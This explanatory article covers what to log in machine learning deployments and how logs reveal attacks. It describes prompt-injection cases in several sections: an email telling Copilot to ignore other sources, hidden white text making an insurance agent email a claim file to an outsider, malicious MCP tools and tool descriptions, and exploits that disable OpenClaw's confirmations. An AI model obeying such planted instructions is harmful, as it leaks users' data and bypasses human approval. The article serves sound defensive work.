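# Security logs for machine learning systems: what to record and how the records reveal attacks

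## Machine learning deployments, attacks on them and security logs

A security log is a running record of events in a computer system, which an organisation keeps to detect and investigate attacks. Security log analytics for machine learning applies this practice to systems built around a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour is learned from patterns in data rather than written as rules by a programmer. The organisation records who used the model or the machines it runs on, what they did and what the system returned. Analysts or software then search the records for theft, misuse and intrusion.

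Much of this is ordinary computer security, but an attack on a model can consist entirely of permitted requests. An intruder in a company network usually does something odd eventually, such as running a program the company didn't install. Someone who copies a model by asking it a hundred thousand questions may do nothing except ask questions, which is the normal way to use the model.

### One request through a deployment

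An insurance company's staff might use an assistant built on a large language model, which reads and generates text. An employee could ask it to summarise a customer's claim and email the summary to a colleague.

The employee first signs in through an identity service, which checks the password and issues a token, a temporary proof of identity that accompanies every later request. Software that calls the model with no person present usually uses an API key, a long secret string that works for whoever holds it. The *principal* is the person, service or software agent on whose authority an action happens. The request then reaches a gateway, a server in front of the model that checks the token, limits how many requests each account may send and forwards the requests it accepts.

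The application sits behind the gateway. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a guide to the parts of an AI system and their risks, describes two filters around the model, input handling to screen what goes in and output handling to screen what comes out. The application also assembles the text the model reads. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and adds the employee's question. Then it searches the company's document store for relevant passages, here the claim file, and adds those too. This step, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model answer from documents that were not in its training data.

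A serving system runs the model on the assembled text and returns the output. If the output is a request to use a tool, in this case the email system, the application carries out the request and includes the result in the model's next input. A system that repeats this loop is called an *agent*. One question from the employee can lead to many model calls and tool calls before the agent answers.

Several systems log the same request. The sign-in produces an *access record*, which shows who signed in, which permission they used, and which resource they reached or failed to reach. The exchange with the model produces an *interaction record*, which holds the input, output, model version and metadata. The agent's loop produces an *agent trace*, the ordered record of model calls, tool calls, data read and results. When an administrator changes the configuration, for example by granting a permission,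 installing a new model version or turning off logging, the change produces a *control-plane record*, which is separate from the handling of any request.

Storage holds two valuable things, the training data and the model. The data stay there from collection through filtering and into training. The model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training the developer saves checkpoints, each kept until a later one overwrites it, and the finished model usually goes to a central repository called a model hub. Anyone who gets into the storage can steal or alter these files, and Google rates tampering with weights as potentially as damaging as tampering with code. A company that rents a model from a provider over the internet does not hold the weights, so if somebody copies them, the evidence is in the provider's logs, which the company will not see.

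### The attacks

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An *adversarial input* is an ordinary input that has been changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model makes a mistake. For example, researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision model classified them as speed limit signs. An attacker without access to the model's internals can still find a change that works by submitting many variants and observing the outputs, and these queries can be logged.

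*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. It is usually called *distillation* when the attacker trains a new model on those answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this method cannot produce an exact copy. Attackers seldom need one, because a model that does the task about as well is still useful. They can also develop and test adversarial inputs on it without leaving any record in the owner's logs.

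*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Developers can limit this attack by training with differential privacy, which bounds how much any one record can affect the resulting model. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training data.

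In *data poisoning*, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or changes examples so that the model learns something false. In one variant, a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern that the attacker chose. The attacker acts before the model answers any queries, so an investigator would look at the records of who wrote to the data store, though even these can be empty. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit, includes a study of ten popular datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Enough expired domains were for sale that a buyer could have replaced part of the data without touching the victim's machines.

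*Prompt injection* works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. An attacker adds instructions to that text to override the developer's. The user can type these instructions (direct injection), or a third party can place them in an email, web page or document that the system later reads (indirect injection). Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated indirect injection on Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. They sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier and instructions to ignore other sources. When a user asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details, it gave the attacker's account. The access records for such an attack list only the victim, because the victim made the request.

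*Use of stolen credentials* requires no knowledge of machine learning. The attacker steals a password or an API key and sends requests that the gateway accepts as genuine. In a 2024 case that MITRE lists as LLM Jacking, intruders used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted language models and set up a relay so that other criminals could use them. The security company Sysdig found the operation, analysed it from Amazon's cloud logs and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for one model.

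*Insider theft or sabotage* occurs when an employee or contractor misuses permissions they already have. An engineer might copy the weights to a private drive or alter the training data. Each step can look like normal work, so the investigator has to judge whether the person had a legitimate reason to do it then.

### Log records and the software that searches them

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets. A log consists of entries, each concerning one event, meaning one observable occurrence. Each entry, or *log record*, is a timestamped statement that the event happened, with its source and details. An invented example might read "09:14:07, gateway, account 4471, model version 12, request accepted". The guide is a draft intended to replace NIST's 2006 advice, and NIST is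 still working through public comments, according to its *Log Management* page.

A log contains only what someone arranged to record. If a service discards the text of its prompts, analysts cannot recover it later.

Each system keeps its own records. A *SIEM* (security information and event management) system collects records from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. Much of the work is making the records comparable. One source may label a field "src_ip" while another labels the same field "sourceAddress", and clocks may be set to different time zones. Both examples come from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from several governments' security agencies. The other task is making sure that all the relevant systems send their records. If only ten of an organisation's twelve sign-in servers do so, the SIEM cannot detect an intruder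 on the other two. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* also advises against sending every available log to the SIEM, because the surplus makes good detection harder to set up. The remaining logs can be kept in cheaper storage.

There are two broad ways to search logs for attacks. A *fixed detection rule* is a condition that an analyst writes in advance to trigger an alert, such as someone turning off logging or one account sending more than a set number of queries in an hour. Rules take little computation and are easy to explain, but they catch only what their writers foresaw, and an attacker who learns a threshold can stay under it. *Anomaly detection* flags departures from a *behaviour baseline*, a statistical description of what a user, service or group normally does. It can catch an attack that nobody has described yet, but it can also flag an employee who has changed jobs, and it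 needs a large amount of data to work at all. Neither method works well against an attacker whose queries resemble everyone else's.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a detector goes through 10,100 accounts in a month, and attackers control 100 of them. These counts are invented, to show how the standard measures work:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
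| Harmless accounts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Total | 290 | 9,810 | 10,100 |

*Recall* is the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless accounts that it flags, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, here 90 of 290, or about 31%.

More than two in three of the detector's alerts are false, because harmless accounts outnumber malicious ones a hundred to one. The first two figures alone would make the detector look good. A detection claim that includes recall but not the other two measures is therefore hard to use.

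Too many false alarms cause what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call alert fatigue, and analysts then miss real incidents or get to them late. If too many incidents go undetected, a team may assume it is safe because it sees few alerts. The agencies think excessive false alarms are the more common problem, because teams prefer to collect too much. False alarms do more harm when software acts on alerts automatically, for instance by cutting off an account, because a mistake then interrupts someone's legitimate work.

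### During an attack and afterwards

Security staff use the same records to detect attacks in progress, so that somebody can intervene, and to investigate attacks afterwards. Detection software has to judge each event within seconds or minutes, using only the records that have arrived so far, and it has to do this for all users' traffic. An investigator already knows that something happened, often from a bill or a complaint, and can spend days on the records of a few accounts to work out how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they still have access.

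A log can be useful for detecting an attack but poor for investigating it, or the reverse. A jump in spending may be enough to detect a stolen API key, and the text of the prompts adds little. But an investigator needs that text to find out what the thief used the model for, so it must still be available when the investigation begins. Extraction spread over months is the opposite case, because the queries may look normal on any single day but unusual when examined together.

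Vassilev and colleagues list logging among the defences against direct prompt injection because the operator can use logs to ban users whose intentions look malicious, or to study a successful injection and repair the weakness. They also say that knowing when a model is under attack remains a challenge for the field. For adversarial inputs, they cite Florian Tramèr's result that building a detector for such inputs is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, which is a hard problem.

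### Where the idea came from

An early proposal to audit machine learning systems through their logs came in an October 2018 keynote, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018). Papernot examined how each of Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic design principles for secure computer systems applied to models. One principle, compromise recording, holds that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace elaborate mechanisms for preventing it. This suited models because nobody could verify in advance that a model would behave securely on every input, and because many services barely checked who was sending queries, which made it difficult to keep attackers out.

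An audit in this scheme has two parts, better recording and later analysis. The designer begins with the security policy, because what counts as a violation determines what to log. Papernot called the design of such systems "still largely an open problem" and offered sketches, the most developed of which concerned training. In a method named PATE, several "teacher" models, each trained on a separate slice of sensitive data, vote on the labels from which a "student" model learns. The system saves the vote counts for every label, and a program then uses them to calculate how much of the privacy budget, the permitted leakage, the training has used. This works because differential privacy defines exactly what the auditor is looking for.

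Queries to a finished model have no such definition, and the proposals for auditing them are less precise. For membership inference, the operator could log each query that matches a training record exactly or nearly, and treat a large number of them in a short time as a sign of attack. Papernot gave this as an illustration and did not test it. The analyser would need access to the training data, which may be the organisation's most sensitive data, and a hospital rechecking former patients whose records are in that data would set off a false alarm. For model theft, the owner could plant a watermark, a distinctive response to chosen inputs, and check for it in any suspected copy they can query. Papernot called auditing for the reconnaissance that precedes extraction a strong use case, but conceded that it was unclear how to tell those queries from legitimate ones. The logs would also become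 targets and would have to be tamperproof.

Two years later, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) took up the idea from the security analyst's side in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft paper that shares its main title with the NIST taxonomy. After interviews at 28 organisations, they wrote that security analysts had no view into machine learning systems. They proposed that developers list the attacks that would hurt their organisation, carry them out against their own system, and check that the resulting events can be traced back to the attack. Those events should then be exportable to an ordinary SIEM, where an analyst can keep an audit trail. This solves part of Papernot's difficulty, because a team that doesn't know in advance which details to log can stage an extraction attack and see what traces it leaves.

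Siva Kumar and colleagues also wanted detection rules in a shared format, so that one analyst's work could protect many organisations. They wanted a common catalogue of attacks on models too. MITRE's catalogue, which dates from October 2020, lists whether each technique has been used in a real attack or only shown to be feasible. Even with a catalogue, the staged test has a limit. A developer who runs an extraction attack against an otherwise idle system will easily find the queries because the log contains nothing else, but on a working day they would be mixed with every other customer's queries and harder to find.

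## What a deployment should record

A team can stage an attack, as Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed, to find out which events its system already logs. To decide what else to log, the team can start from the questions an investigator will later ask, such as who sent a request, what the model read and what happened as a result. A field is worth storing if an investigator would need it to answer one of those questions.

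Every record should include the time and time zone, so that investigators can put events from different systems in order, and the outcome, so that they can tell a refused request from a successful one. It should also include the principal on whose authority the action happened and a *correlation identifier*, a value that several systems copy into their records so that an investigator can follow one request through all of them.

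### Six families of records

A deployment needs records of its training data, its model files, and the machines and network it runs on, in addition to access records, control-plane records, interaction records and agent traces. Several fields below use a hash, a short value that software computes from a file or text and that changes if the content does.

| Family | Field | Question that has no answer without it |
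|---|---|---|
| Access | Account, or a label for the API key | Which credential must the company cancel? |
| | Network address and client software | Did the owner send this, or someone with a stolen key? |
| | Permission used and resource reached | What could the intruder read? |
| | Refused attempts | Did someone test the locks before getting in? |
| Control plane | Who made the change, and how they signed in | Did an administrator do this, or someone using their account? |
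| | Old and new settings | Which protection was missing, and since when? |
| | Changes to logging | Did nothing happen that night, or was nothing recording it? |
| Interactions | Versions of the model and system prompt | Can the team reproduce the answer? |
| | Full input, with retrieved passages | Did the instruction come from the user or from a document? |
| | Output, with any scores | What did the attacker learn? |
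| | Filter decisions | Did the filter miss the attack, or did the application ignore its warning? |
| Agent steps | Agent, and the user it acts for | Whose permission did the action rest on? |
| | Data read, with source and version | Which document carried the instruction? |
| | Tool, its version and description, arguments and result | What did the agent actually do? |
| | Human approval, if any | Did a person see the action before it happened? |
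| | Changes to the agent's memory | Did an earlier request plant this behaviour? |
| Training data and model files | Source and author of each data change | Who added the poisoned examples? |
| | Identifier linking a training run to its data and weights | Which models learned from them? |
| | Hash of the weights at saving and loading | Is the model in use the one the team trained? |
| | Reads and copies, with sizes | Did someone take the weights? |
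| Host and network | Programs started | Did the model's output run code on the machine? |
| | Destination and volume of outgoing traffic | Where did the data go? |

The access record holds a label instead of the API key itself, because anyone who can read the log could copy the key.

Control-plane records are especially useful when an attacker changes settings before running commands. MITRE describes one such attack, which researchers at the company DepthFirst demonstrated in February 2026 against OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices. When a victim clicked a malicious link, a script stole the token for OpenClaw's control interface. The script then turned off the setting that asks the user to confirm actions, moved the agent out of its isolated container and ran commands on the computer itself. Those commands might look like the agent's normal work, but it is hard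 to find an innocent explanation for turning off confirmation just before them.

The output field should cover everything the system revealed, even by accident. In another MITRE case, researchers found that Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in message headers, and they sent many emails to collect the scores. If the operator had logged only whether each message passed, an investigator would not know how much the researchers had learned.

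An agent's trace doesn't show what happens inside the tools it calls. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In 2025 someone published an MCP tool that impersonated the email service Postmark. It worked as expected until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, and then an update added the attacker's address to the blind-copy line of every email. An agent using the tool would have requested a message to one recipient, and its trace would show only that recipient. An investigator would need the mail service's own record to find the second recipient, and the tool's version number to find the cause.

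For training data, MITRE recommends recording the history of each dataset's source and every modification. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, also recommends giving each training run a unique identifier, so that a team can reconstruct how it made a given model. Records of who submitted what can also expose poisoning while it is happening. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family and traced them to samples that had arrived on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time, and somebody had used a tool to generate them as variants of one file.

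Some attacks on machine learning teams never involve the model and can be visible only in host and network records. MITRE lists a malicious package called torchtriton, which shared its name with a component of the machine learning library PyTorch. When developers installed it, the package sent out their password files and other data disguised as lookups of internet addresses.

### One injected instruction, followed through five records

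Suppose an employee of the insurance company, account u-2207, asks the assistant to summarise a repair estimate that a garage uploaded for claim 8841 through the public claims portal. White text on the estimate's last page tells the assistant to email the whole claim file to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The deployment should then hold these five records, all with the correlation identifier c-58d1. The values are invented.

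| Time (UTC) | Record | Principals | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.2 | Access record from the gateway | User u-2207 | Sign-in token valid; office address 10.4.8.17; permission "use assistant"; allowed |
| 10:02:11.9 | Agent trace: data read | User u-2207; agent claims-assistant | Document D-5520, version 1, hash 9c41…; source: claims portal, outside party |
| 10:02:15.0 | Interaction record | User u-2207; agent claims-assistant | Model version 12; system prompt version 31; input: the user's request and the full estimate, hidden text included; output: request to use send_email |
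| 10:02:15.5 | Agent trace: tool call | User u-2207; agent claims-assistant | send_email version 2.3; to archive@example.net; attachment claim-8841.pdf; no human approval; result: sent as message m-6610 |
| 10:02:15.9 | Access record from the mail server | User u-2207; agent claims-assistant | Message m-6610; one recipient, archive@example.net; 4.2 MB; accepted |

A further model call would then produce the summary that the employee sees, and leave another interaction record.

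An investigator would probably read these from the bottom up, because people would first notice that a claim file had gone to a stranger. The message number leads to the tool call, and the tool call's correlation identifier leads to the interaction record. The input in that record shows that the instruction was in the estimate and that the employee asked only for a summary. The document number then leads to the portal's record of the upload, which happened days earlier under a different correlation identifier. The portal's record includes the garage's account.

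If the records named only the user, u-2207, an innocent employee, would appear to have leaked the file. If they named only the agent, the investigator could not tell whose permissions it had used, or therefore which other files it could have reached. MITRE advises that an agent acting for a user should have no permission the user lacks, and that tools should receive the identity and permissions of the agent calling them. If a mail server received only the agent's identity, its log would omit the user, so the tool call needs to include the user's identity too.

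The gateway should create the correlation identifier and ignore any that arrives with the request. Otherwise an attacker could reuse another customer's identifier and mix their own actions into that customer's history. Each system then passes the identifier to the next. An outside service may discard it, leaving the message number m-6610 as the only link between the tool call and the mail server.

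A correlation identifier covers one request, but some injections take effect in a later one. In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant instructions in OpenClaw's future system prompts, after which an attacker could keep issuing commands. An investigator would find the harmful action under one identifier and its cause under another. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update to an agent's memory and keeping earlier versions known to be good. If the recorded source includes the identifier of the request that wrote the update, the investigator can trace the later request back to the web page.

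### From attack to record to signal

| Attack | Records that can show it | Signal to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Interaction records | A run of nearly identical inputs, ending when the model's answer changes |
| Model extraction | Interaction and access records, joined across accounts | Many varied queries that work through a subject systematically; accounts with shared addresses or payment details |
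| Membership inference | Interaction records, compared with the training data | Many close copies of training records in a short time |
| Data poisoning | Records of data changes and model files | A burst of similar additions from one source; a dataset whose hash no longer matches |
| Direct prompt injection | Interaction records | Attempts to override the developer's instructions; the same request reworded after each refusal |
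| Indirect prompt injection | Agent traces and the full model input | A tool call that the user did not ask for, soon after the agent read an outside document |
| Malicious tool or package | Installation, host and network records; the outside service's own log | Traffic to a new destination soon after an update |
| Stolen credentials | Access records and bills | A new location, models the account never used before, a jump in spending |
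| Insider theft or sabotage | Storage, host and control-plane records | Bulk reads of weights with no release planned; logging turned off |

The signals result from how the attacks work, but most of them also have innocent causes. For example, a developer testing an application will send nearly identical inputs for hours, and employees at a company's new office will sign in from a new location.

Some rows need evidence from more than one organisation. A company that rents its model can see its own employees' requests, but only the provider can compare accounts across customers, which may be necessary to detect extraction. The provider may receive all of that company's requests under a single API key and be unable to tell one employee from another.

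An attack can also span more than one row. MITRE describes an exercise in which a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to test it, used a valid account to enter a network, found the model file and training data, and copied them out by ordinary means. The team then developed adversarial inputs offline and submitted them to the model's API only at the end, to check that they worked. Interaction records would contain no trace of the attack until those inputs arrived, after the theft.

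### What security guidance and technical conventions ask for

MITRE's catalogue of attacks and defences includes a logging measure, AML.M0024, under which operators log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, they also log intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. The measure does not cover the identity of the user behind the agent, which the insurance investigator needed to determine whose permissions the agent had used.

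MITRE links this measure to 18 techniques, including model extraction, membership inference, prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools. The list omits data poisoning, the use of valid accounts, adversarial inputs and theft by ordinary intrusion. Omitting adversarial inputs is debatable, since an attacker who searches for one by querying the model leaves inputs in the log. The other three are missing because of what the measure collects. MITRE's catalogue covers poisoning in a separate entry on the history of datasets, which a team that reads only the "logging" entry will miss. MITRE also suggests that logging can discourage attackers who want to stay hidden, but offers no evidence of how often it does.

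Government agencies give similar advice. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in other countries, recommends logging inputs such as prompts, within the limits of privacy law, so that operators can audit and investigate misuse. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, adds outputs, intermediate states and errors. It also recommends monitoring the model's configuration for unauthorised changes, a step that AML.M0024 does not include.

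Neither MITRE nor the agencies specify field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software, does. Its main users are developers looking for faults, delays and costs, and the choice of fields reflects that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has a table of fields for a single model call, with a requirement level for each:

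| Requirement level | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; provider |
| Required in certain cases | Model requested; conversation identifier; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered; response identifier; length of input and output |
| Only if the developer opts in | Input; output; system instructions; tool definitions |

The table has no field for the user. An application can follow it completely and still leave records that show what each call cost but not who made it, unless the developer adds a user identity or joins the records to the gateway's. The conversation identifier may also be missing, because the logging software should fill it in only when it has one readily available.

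OpenTelemetry leaves tool definitions out by default because they can be large, and advises against collecting them routinely. These definitions describe each tool to the model, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an MCP tool whose description contained instructions for the agent to read files containing credentials and pass their contents to the tool as an argument. With only the default fields, an investigator would have no copy of the text that caused the theft. Storing a hash of each definition with every call, and the full text once whenever it changes, would avoid most of the extra storage.

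OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as in development. Its guidance is that libraries using version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep doing so unless the operator chooses otherwise, so two applications in one company can use different names for the same field. A detection rule that searches for only one name will miss the other application's traffic without reporting an error. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing model traffic, notes that the conventions now cover agent steps and MCP calls, including how to pass a request's identifier between client and server.

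### Legal duties in the European Union

All of that advice is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. The EU AI Act creates legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An assistant that only summarises insurance claims may well be outside both groups.

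The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer (the organisation using the system) during use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

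None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The amended Act also lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26, for some product systems where other EU law gives equal protection.

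For most high-risk systems Article 12 names purposes and leaves the fields to the provider. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, for example a system that compares faces from a camera with a database:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

These fields are less useful to a security investigator than to someone checking whether the police stopped the wrong person. A person who alters their appearance to defeat the system is trying to produce no match, and the minimum does not require the operator to keep the input when there is no match. The list also includes the people who verified a result but not the person who ran the search. If an officer looked up a former partner and found nothing, the required record would contain only the search's start and end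 times and the name of the database. Operators can record more than the minimum, and a security team would have good reason to do so.

Model extraction also fits Article 12's purposes poorly. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but someone who copies a hiring model may harm only its owner. A log can therefore satisfy the law and still contain little that helps detect the theft.

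Two draft standards are meant to fill in the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version of an international draft on AI system logging, defines common capabilities and an information model for events. An organisation would use it with a risk management system, which determines which events matter. The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a European draft, also covers logging. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to select events, what deployers should monitor and special provisions for remote biometric identification, and it refers to the international draft. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached the final draft stage and the European framework was out for comment. Standards are voluntary, but the European framework is intended for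 harmonisation under the Act, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply.

### Full text, metadata, hashes or redaction

The biggest disagreement is over whether to log the text of prompts and answers. MITRE advises logging both, while OpenTelemetry leaves them out unless the developer opts in. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives privacy as the first reason, because users may type in sensitive or identifying information. The two bodies also expect different people to read the data. Operational data often goes to a monitoring system that many of a company's developers can open, whereas few people should be able to read a security log.

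Another objection to logging full text is its volume. A company with a million model calls a day, each with 32 kilobytes of input, would store 32 gigabytes of text a day, or nearly six terabytes in six months. A kilobyte of metadata per call would add up to one gigabyte a day. Agents make the difference larger because each call usually repeats the conversation so far. A document that an agent reads at the start of a twenty-call task can appear in the log twenty times. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash removes most of this repetition.

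What an investigator loses with each alternative depends on the attack. If the insurance company stored only metadata for its interaction record, it would have the time, the model version and the length of the input. If it also kept the tool call's arguments, which are content too, it could see that the claim file went to archive@example.net. But it couldn't tell whether the instruction came from the estimate or from the employee. Metadata is usually enough, however, to detect a stolen API key.

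Hashes show whether two texts are identical, so the investigator could confirm that the estimate now in the document store is the one the model read, and find every other request that used it. If the garage had since replaced the file, the hash would show only that the content had changed. An attacker can give every copy of an injected document a different hash by changing one character in each, and the queries in an extraction attack vary too much for their hashes to match. Hashing only partly protects privacy, because anyone can guess a short text such as a claim number, hash each guess and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but then two companies with different keys cannot compare hashes to see whether both were attacked with the same document.

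Redacted text keeps the wording of an injected instruction, which may be enough to recognise the attack. Redaction software will probably remove the attacker's details along with other personal details, since archive@example.net looks like any other email address. If the software always replaces that address with the same substitute, such as "address-17", an investigator can still count the requests that mention it, and a small protected table can hold the real value. Redaction can also miss personal data that an attacker has encoded. HiddenLayer's 2024 test of an injection against Anthropic's computer-using version of Claude used a PDF that contained an encoded command, and personal data encoded in the same way could stay in the log.

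Storing less text can discard evidence of an attack. OpenTelemetry lets logging software shorten inputs, and a log that kept only the first 2,000 characters of the estimate would lose the hidden text on its last page. A company that stored a random 1% of its prompts would have a 1% chance of keeping the one request that contained the injection. But the same sample would keep about 1,000 queries from an extraction attack of 100,000, which might be more than enough to reveal it.

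A company can set separate storage rules for different records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes an optional event that can store inputs and outputs apart from the rest of the trace. The company could send metadata to its SIEM and keep it for a year, but send the text to a separate store that few people can read and delete it after perhaps 30 days. A detection rule could extend that period for particular requests, such as those in which an agent emails a file outside the company. That would save the evidence in the insurance case, but if a slow extraction attack triggered no rule, the company would keep deleting the text of those requests on schedule before anybody knew to look for it.

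## What projects and services record in practice

### What organisations said in 2020

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells cloud and security services, interviewed staff at 28 organisations for their 2020 paper. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before most companies used large language models. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies, five were in healthcare and four were government bodies. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees.

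Three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer about the security of their models. Of the other 25, 22 answered no, but it is not entirely clear what question they were answering. The results table gives it as "Do you secure your ML systems today", while in the text the same 22 report that they lack the right tools. A team that secures its models with poor tools could answer yes to the question in the table and still report lacking the right tools. The paper's introduction also gives a different figure, 25 of 28.

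Neither wording mentions logs, and the paper does not report how many organisations recorded queries to their models. It concludes more generally that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on models or respond to them. Siva Kumar and colleagues contrasted this with an operating system, which can log every program that starts and forward the record to a SIEM.

Few of the organisations saw this as urgent. Five had working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst worried more about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted such attacks, and some organisations expected the provider of a rented model to handle security. Either belief leaves people with little reason to log queries. The sample had no startups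 and leaned heavily towards security-sensitive fields, so organisations in a broader sample might well have been less prepared.

### Code that ought to leave a record

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt most, and the most common answer was data poisoning, chosen by ten. An investigator of a poisoned model needs to know which data the training program read, so the developer has to make the program record this. Bhuiyan and Rahman (2023), in *Log-related Coding Patterns to Conduct Postmortems of Attacks in Supervised Learning-based Projects*, set out to list the places where programs for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, need to create a log record. They define a *log-related coding pattern* as a recurring piece of code that an attacker could exploit and that the program should therefore log.

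They downloaded 103 projects containing 3,004 Python files from ModelZoo, a website that collects machine learning software. In each file they looked for pairs of a verb and an object, such as "load" and "images". They compared the pairs with seven kinds of action, such as reading or deleting data, that earlier research on healthcare software had found essential to log. Then they used four published surveys of attacks to decide whether an attacker could exploit each action. The two researchers sorted the patterns into categories separately, with only moderate agreement, and settled their differences by discussion. The result was 54 patterns in six categories, each linked to one attack:

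| Category | Example of a pattern | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | `wget.download()` | Malformed data or models from the internet |
| Labels | `load_data_and_labels()` | Changing the labels on training examples |
| Pipeline settings | `ArgumentParser()` | Altering physical objects, such as road signs |
| Predictions | `get_tensor()` | Model extraction |
| Pre-trained models | `load_checkpoint()` | Planting a backdoor in a model that others reuse |
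| Training data | `read_csv()` | Data poisoning |

Bhuiyan and Rahman illustrate the last row with an invented case. A data scientist at a medical insurer writes a program to decide claims, and it loads its data with the command `read_csv(path_to_bill)`. Within three months the program is approving claims from people the company doesn't insure. Someone may have fed the program bad examples, but it kept no record of which file it read. They propose adding a logging statement beside the command to record the time, the action, the object, the file name and the name of the possible attack.

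With that statement, the insurer could find out which file the program loaded and when, but not whether somebody had altered the file beforehand, because an altered file can keep its name. A hash of the contents would reveal the change. Naming the attack in the statement also seems unhelpful, since the program would write "data poisoning" every time it loaded data, and an analyst searching for that phrase would find every normal training run.

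Bhuiyan and Rahman next built a tool, LOPSUL, that searches source code for the 54 patterns. They ran it on 278 projects: the original 103, another 109 from GitHub and 66 from GitLab, two sites where programmers share code. It found 12,283 instances in 34,302 files. They report that 22% of the files contained at least one pattern, but the shares by source (13.5% for GitHub, 21.4% for GitLab and 36.8% for ModelZoo) average about 18% when weighted by the number of files. ModelZoo's share is probably high partly because the patterns came from those same files. One pattern, `load_celebA()`, loads a particular collection of celebrity photographs, which few other projects would need.

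The 22% is the share of files with at least one command that should be logged. Bhuiyan and Rahman did not check whether these commands had accompanying logging statements, so a project that logged all of them would get the same score as one that logged none.

A logging statement in the code doesn't guarantee a usable log. Python's standard logging library discards routine messages unless the programmer changes a setting. The program may also write its messages to a temporary machine that the company deletes after training, or leave out details that an investigator needs. In a 2012 study cited by Bhuiyan and Rahman, Ding Yuan and colleagues examined 250 failures in five widely used software systems and could not diagnose 57% of them from the existing logs, even though these were ordinary faults whose causes nobody was trying to hide.

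The choice of patterns matters more than LOPSUL's errors. In a check on 1,000 further files, its average precision was 95% for GitHub and 91% for GitLab, and its average recall was 73% and 81%. For training data, by far the most common category, it found at least 96% of the instances. But the patterns include `open()` and `json.load()`, which Python programs use to read all kinds of files. LOPSUL doesn't trace where the data go, so it cannot distinguish a training set from a settings file. The precision figures don't rule out such mistakes, because the paper's first author labelled the test files using the same categories.

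The list is most useful to a team writing its own training code. It has only two patterns for predictions, and the study does not cover attackers who query a finished model from outside, so a team worried about extraction through an API would get little from it.

Logging every command uses more processor time, memory and storage than logging a selection. In a survey that Bhuiyan and Rahman cite, 44 of 66 practitioners said that logging directly affected processor speed and memory use. *Log-based software monitoring* (Cândido, Aniche and van Deursen, 2021) reviewed 108 papers on software logging and found few studies of how to store logs efficiently.

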